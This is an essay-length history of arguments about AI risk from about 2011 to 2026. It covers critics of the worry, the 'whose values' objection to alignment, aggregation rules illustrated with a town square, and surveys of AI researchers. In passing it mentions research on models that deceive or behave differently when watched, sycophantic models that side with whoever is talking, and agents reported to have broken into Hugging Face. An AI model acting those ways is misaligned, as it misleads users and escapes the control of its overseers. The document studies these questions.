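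The first reason is hard to test. The second is weak, because people who wanted money had better options than MIRI, whose yearly revenue was tiny compared with what Google had paid for DeepMind. Evans also pointed out that GiveWell refused to endorse any of these organisations. But within the year Open Philanthropy, a joint project of GiveWell and the foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was helping to fund the Future of Life Institute's grants.

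Tallinn (2015), one of the wealthy benefactors, wrote *People Must Take Responsibility For Their Actions* for the same collection. He recalled that before the first nuclear test, scientists on the Manhattan Project worked out whether the explosion could burn up the atmosphere. He wanted people to take the same care with AI, which he called common sense. His essay does not mention tiny probabilities or trillions of future people, so Evans's charge of sleight of hand does not apply to it.

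In *The Myth Of AI*, an Edge talk from November 2014, the Microsoft researcher Jaron Lanier argued that technical people who reject religion had rebuilt it with new words. In his view, they expect a threshold after which a new being will hold supreme power, and some await it with joy while others are terrified. He thought both groups were making the same mistake. The comparison has a longer history than his talk implies. *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI*, a post on the blog The Frailest Thing, points to the historian David Noble, who traced a "religion of technology" back about a thousand years.

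Lanier thought the new religion, like some older ones, made money for its priests. His example was automatic translation. For three decades researchers tried and failed to write a compact program that could translate using two dictionaries. In the 1990s IBM and others succeeded by matching phrases against a huge collection of existing human translations. Because slang and news change every day, the companies have to keep collecting new examples from millions of translators, who aren't paid for them and whose earnings keep falling. Lanier argued that when a company presents the result as an intelligent being, customers overlook the translators and the money goes to whoever owns the computers.

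This is a good argument about wages, and it applies with more force to today's language models, which learn from far more people's work. It doesn't depend on whether superintelligence is possible. Lanier also discussed the danger itself. He asked his audience to imagine cheap, home-printed drones that kill people, and argued that it would matter little whether teenagers or an AI had sent them, because either way the drones were what needed controlling. That is sensible advice about drones, but a machine that can plan might find another means that nobody had thought to control.

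### The idea that eats smart people

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer in California, gave the funniest and fullest version of the argument at a conference in Zagreb on 29 October 2016. The text, published on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016), shares its title with Bostrom's book and is subtitled "The Idea That Eats Smart People".

Cegłowski distinguished two ways to judge a strange belief. His example was people in robes who come to your door and say that a UFO will arrive in two years. If you take the inside view, you examine their arguments, which may be so clever that you can't find the flaw. If you take the outside view, you notice that they live in a remote compound and speak in unison, and you close the door. He drew partly on an essay by Alexander, who as a young man was convinced by every crackpot history he read until he read the next one.

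Cegłowski also argued against the substance of the concern. He pointed out that Stephen Hawking, despite his intelligence, could not have talked a cat into a cat carrier, and that a brilliant machine with no body might likewise fail to get people to do what it wanted. He thought that people who struggle to build a secure webcam should not expect to write a flawless conscience for a machine that rewrites itself.

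The talk is best known, though, for its outside arguments. Cegłowski said that believers in superintelligence expect an all-powerful being, and he counted four ways in which it was supposed to make them immortal. They feel they must act at once, "and of course, they need money". Talk of trillions of future lives reminded him of communism, under which the authorities had excused everyday hardship by saying that the world had to be fixed first. He also thought the belief made people behave badly, because those who expect a machine to take over the world conclude that they should take it over first, for everyone's good. His favourite example was Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator and had helped to found OpenAI ten months earlier.

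Matthew Graves replied point by point in MIRI's *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (January 2017). He wrote that an AI with an internet connection could hire somebody to put the cat in the carrier, and that people are much easier to persuade than cats. He agreed that nobody should try to write a flawless conscience for a machine, which was why, he said, researchers were studying systems that have limited tasks and tolerate mistakes.

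Graves said of the outside arguments that a clown who says 2 + 2 = 4 is as easy to mock as one who says it is 5, but only the second claim can be shown to lead to a contradiction. Medicine and religion both promise to heal the sick, he said, and you have to look at the results to tell them apart. He allowed that appearances are useful evidence until you have heard the arguments, but thought they should count for little after that.

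Graves's rule works when people can follow the arguments to the end and check them, which they mostly could not do in 2016. Cegłowski called AI risk "string theory for computer programmers" because it was fun to think about and impossible to test by experiment. A listener who could not test a clever argument could reasonably ask how often similar arguments had been wrong. That reason for doubt is weaker now, because researchers test whether AI models deceive people or behave differently when their input suggests someone is watching, and they can argue about the results. People still share Cegłowski's talk, and Boing Boing's *Is the AI apocalypse a religion in disguise?* recommended it in June 2026.

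Cegłowski's remarks about how people worried about AI behave have held up better than his arguments against the danger itself. OpenAI and Anthropic both warn of catastrophe while building the most capable systems they can, which is close to what he described. Their behavior doesn't show that catastrophe is unlikely.

Cegłowski and Tallinn also told the same story about the Manhattan Project. Cegłowski said that the physicists could rule out burning the atmosphere because they understood nuclear reactions, but that nobody understands minds nearly as well. He then asked his audience to imagine the scientists so absorbed by that question that they forgot they were making nuclear weapons, though the real scientists thought about both.

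### Motives on both sides

A belief can be true even if people hold it for bad reasons. A suspicious motive only removes the evidence that their agreement would otherwise provide. Suppose, with invented figures, that you put the chance of some danger at 5 per cent and then learn that a group of intelligent people believe in it. If such people are eight times as likely to believe in the danger when it is real as when it is not, your estimate should rise to about 30 per cent. If Matthews then convinces you that they would have believed in it either way, because it suits them, their belief is no longer evidence, and your estimate should return to 5 per cent but go no lower.

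Matthews's essay is therefore a reason to discount the enthusiasm of people at conferences, but a weaker reason to discount the ten AI researchers whom Graves listed as sharing the concern, among them Russell, Legg and Geoffrey Hinton. They had no obvious self-interested reason to think that their own field might be dangerous. However, the list used a loose standard for concern, since it included Bart Selman, who had told a magazine that runaway AI deserved the attention of "a few people".

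The same test applies to the sceptics. Lanier explained that every few years somebody promises too much, investors are disappointed, funding dries up and AI researchers' careers end. Researchers who had lived through such an "AI winter" had a stake in calming the public, which the 2009 AAAI panel had advised them to do. In 2015 LeCun worked for Facebook and Ng for Baidu, and both companies were investing heavily in AI. If researchers in their position would have called the danger remote whether or not it was, their saying so is weak evidence that it was.

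Class explains even less about why the two sides differed. LeCun, Ng, Etzioni and Pinker, who thought the worry was misplaced, were also successful men with technical or academic careers. Whether someone worked in AI research probably mattered more, because AI researchers knew more about what the programs of the day could do and also had more to lose from a scare.

Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve more trust. Lanier criticised an industry that he said had been great to him, and Russell had written the textbook that much of the field learned from. Whether an AI company's warnings go against its interest is a harder question, which critics pressed mainly after 2023.

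### The "white guy problem"

Kate Crawford, a scholar of the social effects of AI, made a version of the argument that doesn't depend on the worry being mistaken. In her June 2016 New York Times article *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*, as quoted by Boing Boing, she wrote that the loudest voices in the debate about superintelligence were affluent white men, and that "perhaps for them" the biggest threat was an artificially intelligent apex predator. She argued that for people who already faced bias, the threats had arrived. Programs were helping to decide how long criminals stayed in prison, where the police patrolled, who got a job and who went on a terrorist watchlist.

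Matthews thought that programmers overrate problems that programmers can solve. Crawford pointed instead to people's experience. Someone who has never lost a job or their freedom because of a faulty program has to imagine what a dangerous machine would be like, and may well imagine a predator. She wisely qualified this explanation with "perhaps", because she had no evidence of what these men were thinking.

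Her observation about the voices is easier to check, and it was broadly right, but it also applies to the sceptics. The Montreal panel of December 2015, which included Ng and LeCun, consisted largely of men with senior posts. Ng talked about unemployment there, but nobody on the panel was likely to lose a job to a machine soon. Adding somebody whom a program had wrongly refused bail would have given the panel another danger to discuss, but it would not have shown whether the long-term danger was real.

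Crawford's point is about who decides which dangers get attention, and it would hold even if Bostrom were right about everything. That October, Crawford and Calo (2016) went further in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in Nature. They argued that fears about future AI were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. Whether that is true depends on where time and money go, not on the social position of the people who are afraid.

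Crawford also works in the industry, as a senior principal researcher at Microsoft Research (Times Higher Education, *Kate Crawford*). Microsoft sells the kind of technology she criticises, so her criticism hardly served its interests. Five years after the New York Times article, she applied the argument to the people building AI. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), which she co-wrote, objected that pursuing autonomous machines that outperform people tends to concentrate power in an "engineering elite".

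## 2011 to 2016: the objection that alignment ignores politics

While Crawford asked who decides which dangers get attention, other critics asked who would decide what a controllable machine does. Even if researchers solved value alignment completely, so that an AI system reliably pursued whatever values people gave it, somebody would still have to choose those values. Other people would disagree with the choice, and the machine might be powerful enough to overrule them. These critics thought alignment researchers were politically naive because they treated a disagreement between people as an unsolved problem in computer science.

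### Ice cream and a gunman

Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman made an early version of the objection in "The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence", published in *The New Atlantis* in 2011. Their main target was Yudkowsky, who wanted a "friendly" AI to do what people ask without causing pain, death or bodily changes they haven't agreed to. Keiper and Schulman pointed out that this is almost the same as the first two of Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics, and that Asimov had built his plots on the laws' loopholes.

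They imagined a robot babysitter. A child asks for a bowl of ice cream, which breaks none of Yudkowsky's rules, so the robot should agree. If it knows anything about nutrition, it might refuse, then relent because children need some fat or because this child is very sad. If the child starts eating without permission, the robot has to decide how much force to use. In their other example, an armed robot sees one person about to shoot another and can stop it only by shooting the gunman. Someone gets hurt either way, and the right choice may change if the gunman is a police officer.

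Keiper and Schulman thought that better prediction would not settle such cases, because people disagree about how much each outcome matters. They wrote that to guarantee that robots act ethically, "we would first have to solve all of ethics", and probably the rest of philosophy.

That asks too much, because parents leave their children with teenagers who have not solved any part of ethics, and a sensible teenager calls the parents about the ice cream. A robot could do the same. It would have no time to call anyone about the gunman, but police officers face the same choice, and they follow rules made by legislators and courts. A robot can therefore act acceptably without a complete moral theory if it knows who has authority over the matter. Keiper and Schulman came closest to this political question when they warned libertarians, many of whom liked the idea of advanced AI, that even machines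 built for private customers might leave less room for liberty.

### Elkus's essay

Five years later the writer Adam Elkus asked about authority directly in *How to Be Good* (2016), a Slate essay criticising Stuart Russell, who wanted to build AI "provably aligned with human values". Russell had explained how a machine might learn those values in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). In his example, a domestic robot sees its owner crawl out of bed, grind up some brown things in a noisy machine and then look happy, and infers that people value coffee in the morning. Books, films and the web would teach it much more, including "who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why".

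Elkus replied that there is no single set of human values to observe. A machine that watches one society learns that society's values. The psychologist Joseph Henrich and two colleagues had shown that findings about people in rich Western democracies often don't hold elsewhere.

Elkus then argued that values make sense only in a social setting. In the 1980s, engineers built expert systems by turning a specialist's knowledge into rules, and sociologists asked whether all human behaviour could be written down as rules. Steve Woolgar thought that successful AI would vindicate the philosophers who said it could. Harry Collins was sceptical, and argued in 1990 that every community knows things that are difficult or impossible to represent in a computer. To greet someone, pray or write a love letter, you need to understand what other people expect. Elkus's example was a Japanese robot that cares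 for old people, which behaves acceptably only because its programmers understand Japanese society. He found talk about a machine's values circular, because the values always come from the people around it.

That led Elkus to ask whose values the machine would learn. If it learned about American race relations from films, it might learn from *The Birth of a Nation*, which glorifies the Ku Klux Klan. Supporters of Donald Trump and of Bernie Sanders would want it to learn different things. Elkus also thought that Russell's talk of "tradeoffs" and "value functions" assumed that the machine should be a utilitarian, adding up benefits and harms. Much as Matthews had complained about the class of people who worried about AI, Elkus asked what gave well-off white male scientists the right to determine a machine's values. He thought the hard problem was deciding which humans should have "the social,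 political, and economic power to make A.I. obey their values", and that no amount of data would solve it.

Elkus quoted Russell unfairly. Quanta had asked about differences in human values, and Russell called them "an intrinsic problem". He added that you could say machines should err on the side of doing nothing where values conflict, but said this "might be difficult". Elkus left out both remarks and presented the middle of the answer as a confident reassurance.

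### What the replies conceded

Conn (2016), in *When AI Journalism Goes Bad*, replied for the Future of Life Institute six days later. She pointed out that in January Russell had told an audience at CERN that "values differ across individuals and cultures". A machine could also study every film along with its reviews and how public reactions changed over the years. That is a good reply about *The Birth of a Nation*, because the machine would learn how many people came to despise it.

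She seemed not to notice how much she conceded about power when she wrote that societies, officials, policy makers and the robot's owners, among others, would have to decide the values. A government and a robot's owner may want opposite things, and she didn't explain whose wishes should prevail. She also took Elkus to mean that Russell had no right to work on the problem, but Elkus had questioned his right to settle it.

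Matt Scherer, who wrote a blog on law and AI, was also annoyed with Elkus but agreed with more of the essay. In *Too smart for our own good?*, a post that the Future of Life Institute republished, he accused Elkus of attacking strawmen. He also pointed out that many people reject utilitarianism, including individualists such as Ayn Rand and religious leaders such as Pope John Paul II. After the bombing of Nagasaki, President Truman had prayed for God's guidance on how to use atomic weapons. Scherer thought billions of people would want such beliefs to count, but that they were largely absent from AI safety conferences.

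Russell answered in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, citing Elkus's question about white male scientists as an example of a common misunderstanding. Gardels reprints the passage in *Human-Compatible AI*. Russell used "value" as economists do, to mean how much somebody wants a thing, "from pizza to paradise". He wanted machines to learn which life each person on Earth would prefer, and to allow for errors in their predictions. He was not proposing to install a moral code, his own or anyone else's. He added that human survival is not a moral dilemma, and that machines could get most real dilemmas wrong without causing a catastrophe.

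Gardels, who edits the magazine Noema, had argued that people will never agree on one conception of the good life. Russell replied that a machine which maximised the sum of everybody's utilities (how much they want things) would respect these differences. It would follow Chinese people's preferences when an action affected only them, and Americans' preferences when it affected only Americans. If an action affected both groups and they disagreed, whoever or whatever made the decision would have to make trade-offs.

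This refutes the charge that Russell wanted to give machines his own morals. But it also supports Elkus's main point, because somebody has to choose how to make the trade-offs, and adding up everybody's utilities is only one way. Russell himself didn't want to add up everything. He told Gardels that your right to life outweighs another person's religious duty to kill you. Nearly everyone would agree, but a machine can't get that rule by recording preferences, because the rule is a judgement about which preferences should count.

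Russell also made a political choice about whom AIs should serve. *Russell's Human Compatible*, a review on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, objects to his insistence that nobody be allowed to build loyal AIs, which work only to please their owners. Many customers would prefer a loyal AI to one that weighs their wishes against everyone else's. If Russell is right that loyal AIs are too dangerous, some authority has to forbid them, and better algorithms can't do that.

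### Three claims

Critics who ask "whose values?" may be making any of three claims. One is that machines can't learn human values at all. Another is that machines can learn them, but nobody can combine them fairly when people disagree. The third is that a powerful machine is dangerous simply because somebody controls it.

The claim that machines can't learn values has fared worst. Collins came closest to making it, as did Keiper and Schulman, who thought that a being without longings like ours could never be our friend. Language models now write passable love letters, one of Elkus's examples of something a machine would struggle to understand. Collins was right that machines get this knowledge from human communities, since the models learned from an enormous amount of human writing, but they have picked up far more of it than his argument would suggest.

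The values a language model expresses depend on the text it learned from and on the question. Johnson's *Measuring the Machine* (2026) compared language models with the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions. When asked about objecting to homosexual neighbours, the model she tested gave answers closest to those of respondents in Russia and Vietnam and furthest from those in the Netherlands. Probably nobody at the company chose this. Her work is poor evidence about current systems, because it covers models from about 2022 and small changes in wording produced quite different answers. But it shows that a model can pick up the values of particular groups without anybody deciding that it should.

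### One square, two groups

An example makes the other two claims easier to judge. Suppose a town uses an AI system to manage its main square. Seventy residents want music there every evening and thirty want quiet. If music plays on a share *x* of evenings, each music lover's satisfaction is *x* and each quiet lover's is 1 − *x*. Assume the system has learned these preferences perfectly and will carry out any instruction exactly.

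The system still needs a rule for combining the preferences. *Intuitions of Compromise* (2024) discusses three that researchers have tried in AI.

- The *utilitarian* rule adds up everyone's satisfaction. The total is 70*x* + 30(1 − *x*) = 30 + 40*x*, which is highest when *x* = 1, so there is music every evening.
- The *Nash* rule multiplies everyone's satisfaction together. The product is *x*<sup>70</sup>(1 − *x*)<sup>30</sup>, which is highest when *x* = 0.7.
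- The *Rawlsian* rule, named after the philosopher John Rawls, makes the worst-off person as well off as possible. That gives *x* = 0.5.

Now suppose the evenings matter three times as much to the people who want quiet, perhaps because they can't sleep. Their satisfaction becomes 3(1 − *x*), and two of the three answers change.

| Rule | Music, if the evenings matter equally | Music, if they matter three times as much to the quiet group |
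|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | every evening | never |
| Nash | 70% of evenings | 70% of evenings |
| Rawlsian | 50% of evenings | 75% of evenings |

The Rawlsian answer looks perverse because it gives the thirty fewer quiet evenings now that each one is worth so much to them. One quiet evening in four is enough to make them as satisfied as the music lovers.

The utilitarian and Rawlsian answers therefore depend on the factor of three, and it is hard to see how anybody could measure it. The Nash answer doesn't, because the factor raises the product in the same proportion for every schedule. A town could adopt that rule to avoid the measurement, but it would then ignore how much the lost sleep matters. The system could ask people how much they would pay for an evening of quiet, but the rich would offer more. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out that adding up utilities, as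 Russell suggests, assumes that one person's utility is comparable with another's. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin went further and held that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) concludes that, if he was right, no utility function can represent human values completely. The town still has to decide how to use the square tonight, but if Berlin was right, its residents have to choose a weight themselves, because even a cleverer system couldn't discover a correct one.

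Voting doesn't remove the difficulty once there are more than two options. Suppose one resident ranks music first, a market second, and quiet third. Another ranks a market first, quiet second, and music third, and a third resident ranks quiet first, music second, and a market third. Two of the three prefer music to a market, two prefer a market to quiet, and two prefer quiet to music. Whatever the town picks, a majority would rather have something else. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method of turning individual rankings into a consistent collective one breaks at least one condition that seems mild and reasonable.

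The technical part is to find out what the residents want, predict how each schedule would affect them, and carry out the chosen one without side effects. The political part includes choosing the rule and the factor of three, and deciding who counts as a resident and whether the thirty have a right to sleep that no majority can take away. The claim that nobody can combine values fairly is too strong, because towns settle such disputes all the time and most of the losers accept the result. But they accept it largely because they had a say and can try again, and a formula gives them neither opportunity.

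Suppose the owner of the cafés on the square controls the system. If it is perfectly aligned with him, it plays music every evening, whatever the others want, and further progress in alignment only makes it obey him more reliably. The thirty need a council that can overrule him or a court that will hear their complaint. In a town they can also move away. They would have none of these options against somebody who controlled a machine more powerful than any government, so the claim about control becomes more serious as AI improves. The technical work still matters, since a system that nobody can control might please neither the seventy nor the thirty, but it could succeed completely and leave some people worse off.

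### The vase

Part of the criticism soon appeared in work from Russell's own research centre at Berkeley. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018), by a computer scientist and a professor of law and economics, compares a machine's instructions to a contract. A contract to deliver peas on Tuesday doesn't mention hurricanes, and no contract can cover everything. The paper argues that faulty statements of what people want are just as unavoidable.

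*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* borrows an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. A robot that earns a reward for each box it carries across a room will knock over a vase in its path, because the reward doesn't account for the vase. A human worker whose contract doesn't mention vases either will walk around it, because the society around her fills in what the contract leaves out. She knows that the owner might charge her for the breakage or fire her, and that she would feel ashamed.

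A programmer could not simply add a rule about vases, either. If the boxes hold medical equipment for badly injured patients, most people would want the worker to break the vase. But they may not want this if the vase is sacred and the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore wanted machines to learn to read a community's rules and predict what it would punish. They considered this different from learning individual preferences, because a community's rules emerge from how its members treat each other.

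They accepted most of what Elkus had taken from the sociologists, except the pessimism about computers. They also accepted that no measure of social welfare can rest on individual preferences alone, so any collective choice will be misaligned with somebody's values. But communities can be unjust, and a robot that accurately read the rules of a segregated town would help to keep it segregated. Elkus had raised the same worry about *The Birth of a Nation*.

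### Fair procedures

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) starts from that problem. Gabriel, who worked at DeepMind, argued that a machine can't become ethical just by learning from what people do, because people may be doing wrong. Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning, the method Russell favoured, still have to choose whose behaviour the machine studies and whether to leave out fanatics and sociopaths. He concluded that alignment is "political not metaphysical", a phrase he adapted from Rawls. In his view, people need a fair way to choose principles while they go on disagreeing about morality, and they don't need to find the true morality and program it in.

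He suggested three ways to choose and saw problems with each. The first was to start from what people already agree on, such as human rights. Rights against violence have wide support but don't determine which goals a machine should pursue, and rights to food or health care have less support. Published codes of AI ethics don't help much either. A review of 84 of them found that they converged on words like "fairness" and "transparency" but differed on what those words required. Companies had written the largest share, and Africa, Central Asia and South and Central America were under-represented.

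Another way is to ask what people would choose behind Rawls's "veil of ignorance", without knowing who they are. Gabriel thought they would want safe AI, some human control and perhaps a guarantee that AI benefits the worst-off. The veil stops people from favouring themselves, but they may still disagree. In the square, a cautious person might split the evenings equally in case they turned out to want quiet, while a gambler who knew how many people wanted each might choose music every time.

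The third way is to add up opinions or hold votes, which brings back Arrow's problem. Gabriel raised the same objection to Yudkowsky's 2004 idea that AI should carry out what people would want "if we knew more, thought faster" and were better than they are. So Yudkowsky had thought about moral disagreement, though he had not solved it, long before Keiper and Schulman accused his circle of ignoring it.

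Gabriel thought that AI systems with national or international power might need actual democratic endorsement, because people can regard a decision as legitimate even when they dislike it. In principle, he concedes almost everything Elkus asked for, but he doesn't explain how voters could make a company such as his employer obey the result.

### Sharing control

Andrew Critch, who also worked at Russell's centre, and David Krueger of the Université de Montréal treated politics as part of the danger. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), they noted that much safety research dealt with one person giving instructions to one machine. They expected this arrangement to be short-lived, because once somebody could direct a powerful system, other people would want a share in controlling it and rivals would copy it.

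People might cope with that through ordinary politics. In 1987 governments agreed to ban the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. But on 6 May 2010, competing firms' trading programs interacted in a way that briefly crashed the American stock market. Critch and Krueger thought it wise to prepare for the worse outcome, though they didn't try to predict which example AI would follow.

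Critch and Krueger wanted AI systems that several governments or companies could direct together. Groups that share control of a system have less reason to race each other to build one. A group willing to risk everyone's safety for its own cause would also have to persuade partners who don't share that cause. In one version, any member of a mixed committee could order the system to shut down. Critch and Krueger acknowledged drawbacks, such as collusion between companies and the misuse of systems meant for global safety.

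They avoided the question of whose values to follow by focusing on survival. People disagree about what would benefit humanity, they argued, but nearly everybody agrees that extinction would be bad. Russell made a similar point when he remarked that human survival is not a moral dilemma. The argument is a strong answer to critics who think that moral disagreement makes safety research meaningless, but it doesn't settle how much risk to accept, or for whose benefit. Their own example of a group that would gamble with extinction for a political agenda shows that people who want to survive can still disagree about that.

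In a separate post, *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch scored each field out of ten for how much it would help humanity survive AI. He called the scores entirely subjective. Learning a person's preferences, the core of Russell's programme, got one. Computational social choice, the study of how to combine many people's preferences, got seven, and methods for holding the makers of AI systems accountable got eight.

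### Many values in one system

Language models made the argument practical, because one company's model now talks to people all over the world. Training usually includes reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. If 70% of these people share an opinion, the reward tends to favour it every time. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) criticises companies for calling this democratic when it smooths away legitimate differences, though feedback could in principle preserve them.

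Researchers call the alternative pluralistic alignment. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) lists three versions. An "Overton" model presents the range of reasonable opinions. A "steerable" model adopts the outlook a user asks for. A "distributional" model gives each opinion about as often as people hold it, so if seven in ten people favor music, it would favor music in about seven conversations out of ten.

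All three would help a resident who wants to understand the dispute, but the square can't be both loud and quiet at the same time. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) distinguishes representing a disagreement from reaching a shared decision that people accept as legitimate. Some decisions eventually have to favor some opinions over others, including decisions about what goes into a model's "constitution", the written principles that guide its training. A company usually writes that document. Elkus's question about power remains open for these decisions.

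Other recent work deals with how disagreements disappear before anybody votes on them. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) is about models that agree with whoever is talking to them, which could lead both groups in the town to believe the system was on their side. It recommends that a model hold its view under pressure, and that users be able to tell whether it has changed its mind for a reason or merely to please them. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) looks at who defines the categories. If the town's software records only decibels, it can't tell a funeral procession from drunken singing, and a vote on the decibel limit won't correct that.

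Russell has moved in the same direction. He wrote a paper with Vincent Conitzer and others arguing that social choice should guide the use of diverse human feedback. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), which proposes aligning AI systems and institutions together, cites that paper.

The sharpest disagreement is now about what limits to place on the values a fair negotiation can endorse. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations and not their flaws, accepts that training a model towards a single target is a mistake. But it warns that if the parties to a fair negotiation hold harmful values, the procedure may endorse them. It therefore calls for a minimum standard that no agreement can violate. Russell's right to life and Gabriel's human rights would serve the same purpose. Somebody has to set the standard, and people whose values violate it are unlikely to accept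 it.

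## 2014 to 2026: counting what AI researchers believe

In 2015 each side listed names to try to show that the real experts agreed with it. Ramez Naam's list, in Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015), started with Oren Etzioni, and Scott Alexander replied with his list of twelve. Neither list shows how many researchers held each view. Finding that out requires asking a defined group the same question and tracking who doesn't answer.

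A few people had tried to measure opinion in the field before 2014. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, mention a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that the AI pioneer Donald Michie described in 1973. Of those who answered a question about intelligent machines taking over human affairs, about half thought the risk negligible and most of the others thought it substantial. At a conference for the field's fiftieth anniversary in 2006, 41 per cent of 123 voters thought machines would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent thought it would take more than 50 years.

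### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

In 2012 and 2013, while Bostrom was writing *Superintelligence*, he and the philosopher Vincent Müller sent a short questionnaire to 549 people. They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 and 90 per cent chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. They also asked how good or bad the result would be for humanity. They got 170 replies, or 31 per cent.

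| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| Everyone | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

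The overall figures depend on who replied. People who attend conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) are committed to building it, and they were a fifth of the people invited but 42 per cent of those who answered. This affects the estimated dates only slightly, because the groups are at most ten years apart, but it affects the estimates of danger much more. Müller and Bostrom reported an overall chance of about one in three that the result would be bad or extremely bad, compared with about one in five among the Greek researchers and the most cited authors.

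Sceptics may also have stayed away. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI for decades and had been a keynote speaker at Müller's conference, refused to take part in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom then pressed 28 of the people who had not answered, and three responded. The two from the most cited group expected human-level AI earlier than their colleagues did, but three responses are too few to show much about the views of the other 376 non-respondents.

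The respondents were cautious about an intelligence explosion. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within two years of reaching human level, and a 75 per cent chance within 30 years. The most cited authors gave 5 and 50 per cent.

### Etzioni's poll

Etzioni objected to Bostrom's reliance on surveys like this one, and ran his own. In March 2016 the AAAI sent one question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers whom it honours for long and significant contributions to the field. It gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked, "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Of the 80 fellows who replied, none chose the next 10 years, 6 chose 10 to 25 years, 54 chose more than 25 years and 20 chose never.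 AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, gives the details in *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

Etzioni published the results that September under the headline "No, Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". He called 25 years "beyond the foreseeable horizon", which let him group the 54 with the 20.

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Stuart Russell answered Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that Etzioni had asked only about a date, not about a threat to humanity. Russell was one of the 54, and Etzioni was treating his answer as a sign that he wasn't worried. By the same logic, they argued, people should ignore climate change. Bostrom had never claimed that superintelligence was close. The two polls' results were also consistent, because more than half of Bostrom's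 respondents thought it would take more than 25 years to reach a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI.

Dafoe and Russell were right about what Etzioni had asked, but like him they read too much into the numbers. They said that Etzioni could just as easily have said that 75 per cent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable, but his question began with "When", so nobody could answer "probably". They also said that over half of the most cited authors in Bostrom's survey saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad outcome, but that group had only 29 people.

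MIT Technology Review printed a response in which Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He still maintained that scientists should judge statements about risk by data, and that he had supplied such data.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Grace and her colleagues have supplied the most survey data. Since 2016 they have surveyed researchers who publish at the leading AI conferences, keeping most of the questions the same. Their definition of "high-level machine intelligence" is stricter than Müller and Bostrom's because it requires machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The table combines AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* and *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* with a detailed account of the latest round from the Hungarian news site Portfolio, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026).

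| Survey | Researchers | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | Median chance of the worst outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 5% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 5% |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 10% |

For 2016 and 2022, "worst outcomes" means that the long-run effect of advanced AI is "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". For 2023 and 2024, it means human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

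AI Impacts did not publish the 2024 round of its survey until September 2026, when the answers were more than 18 months old. Respondents had given them well before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. AI Impacts invited 19,874 people, and 2,052 (about 10 per cent) replied. After it removed those it had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained.

In that round, 72 per cent wanted more or much more research on AI safety, compared with 70 per cent in 2023, according to DailyAI. Many of them did not favour slower AI development. Asked which global pace of development over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent of respondents chose a faster one, 29 per cent the current one and 34 per cent a slower one. The share choosing a much slower pace rose from 5 to 9 per cent in a year.

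*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) found that 68 per cent of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5 per cent or more. Among the 2024 respondents, 83 per cent were substantially or extremely concerned that AI would make false information easier to spread over the next thirty years, while 46 per cent were as concerned about a powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

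### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation. The median date in the 2024 round was 2098, 56 years later than the date for every task. The gap in 2023 was more than 69 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods.

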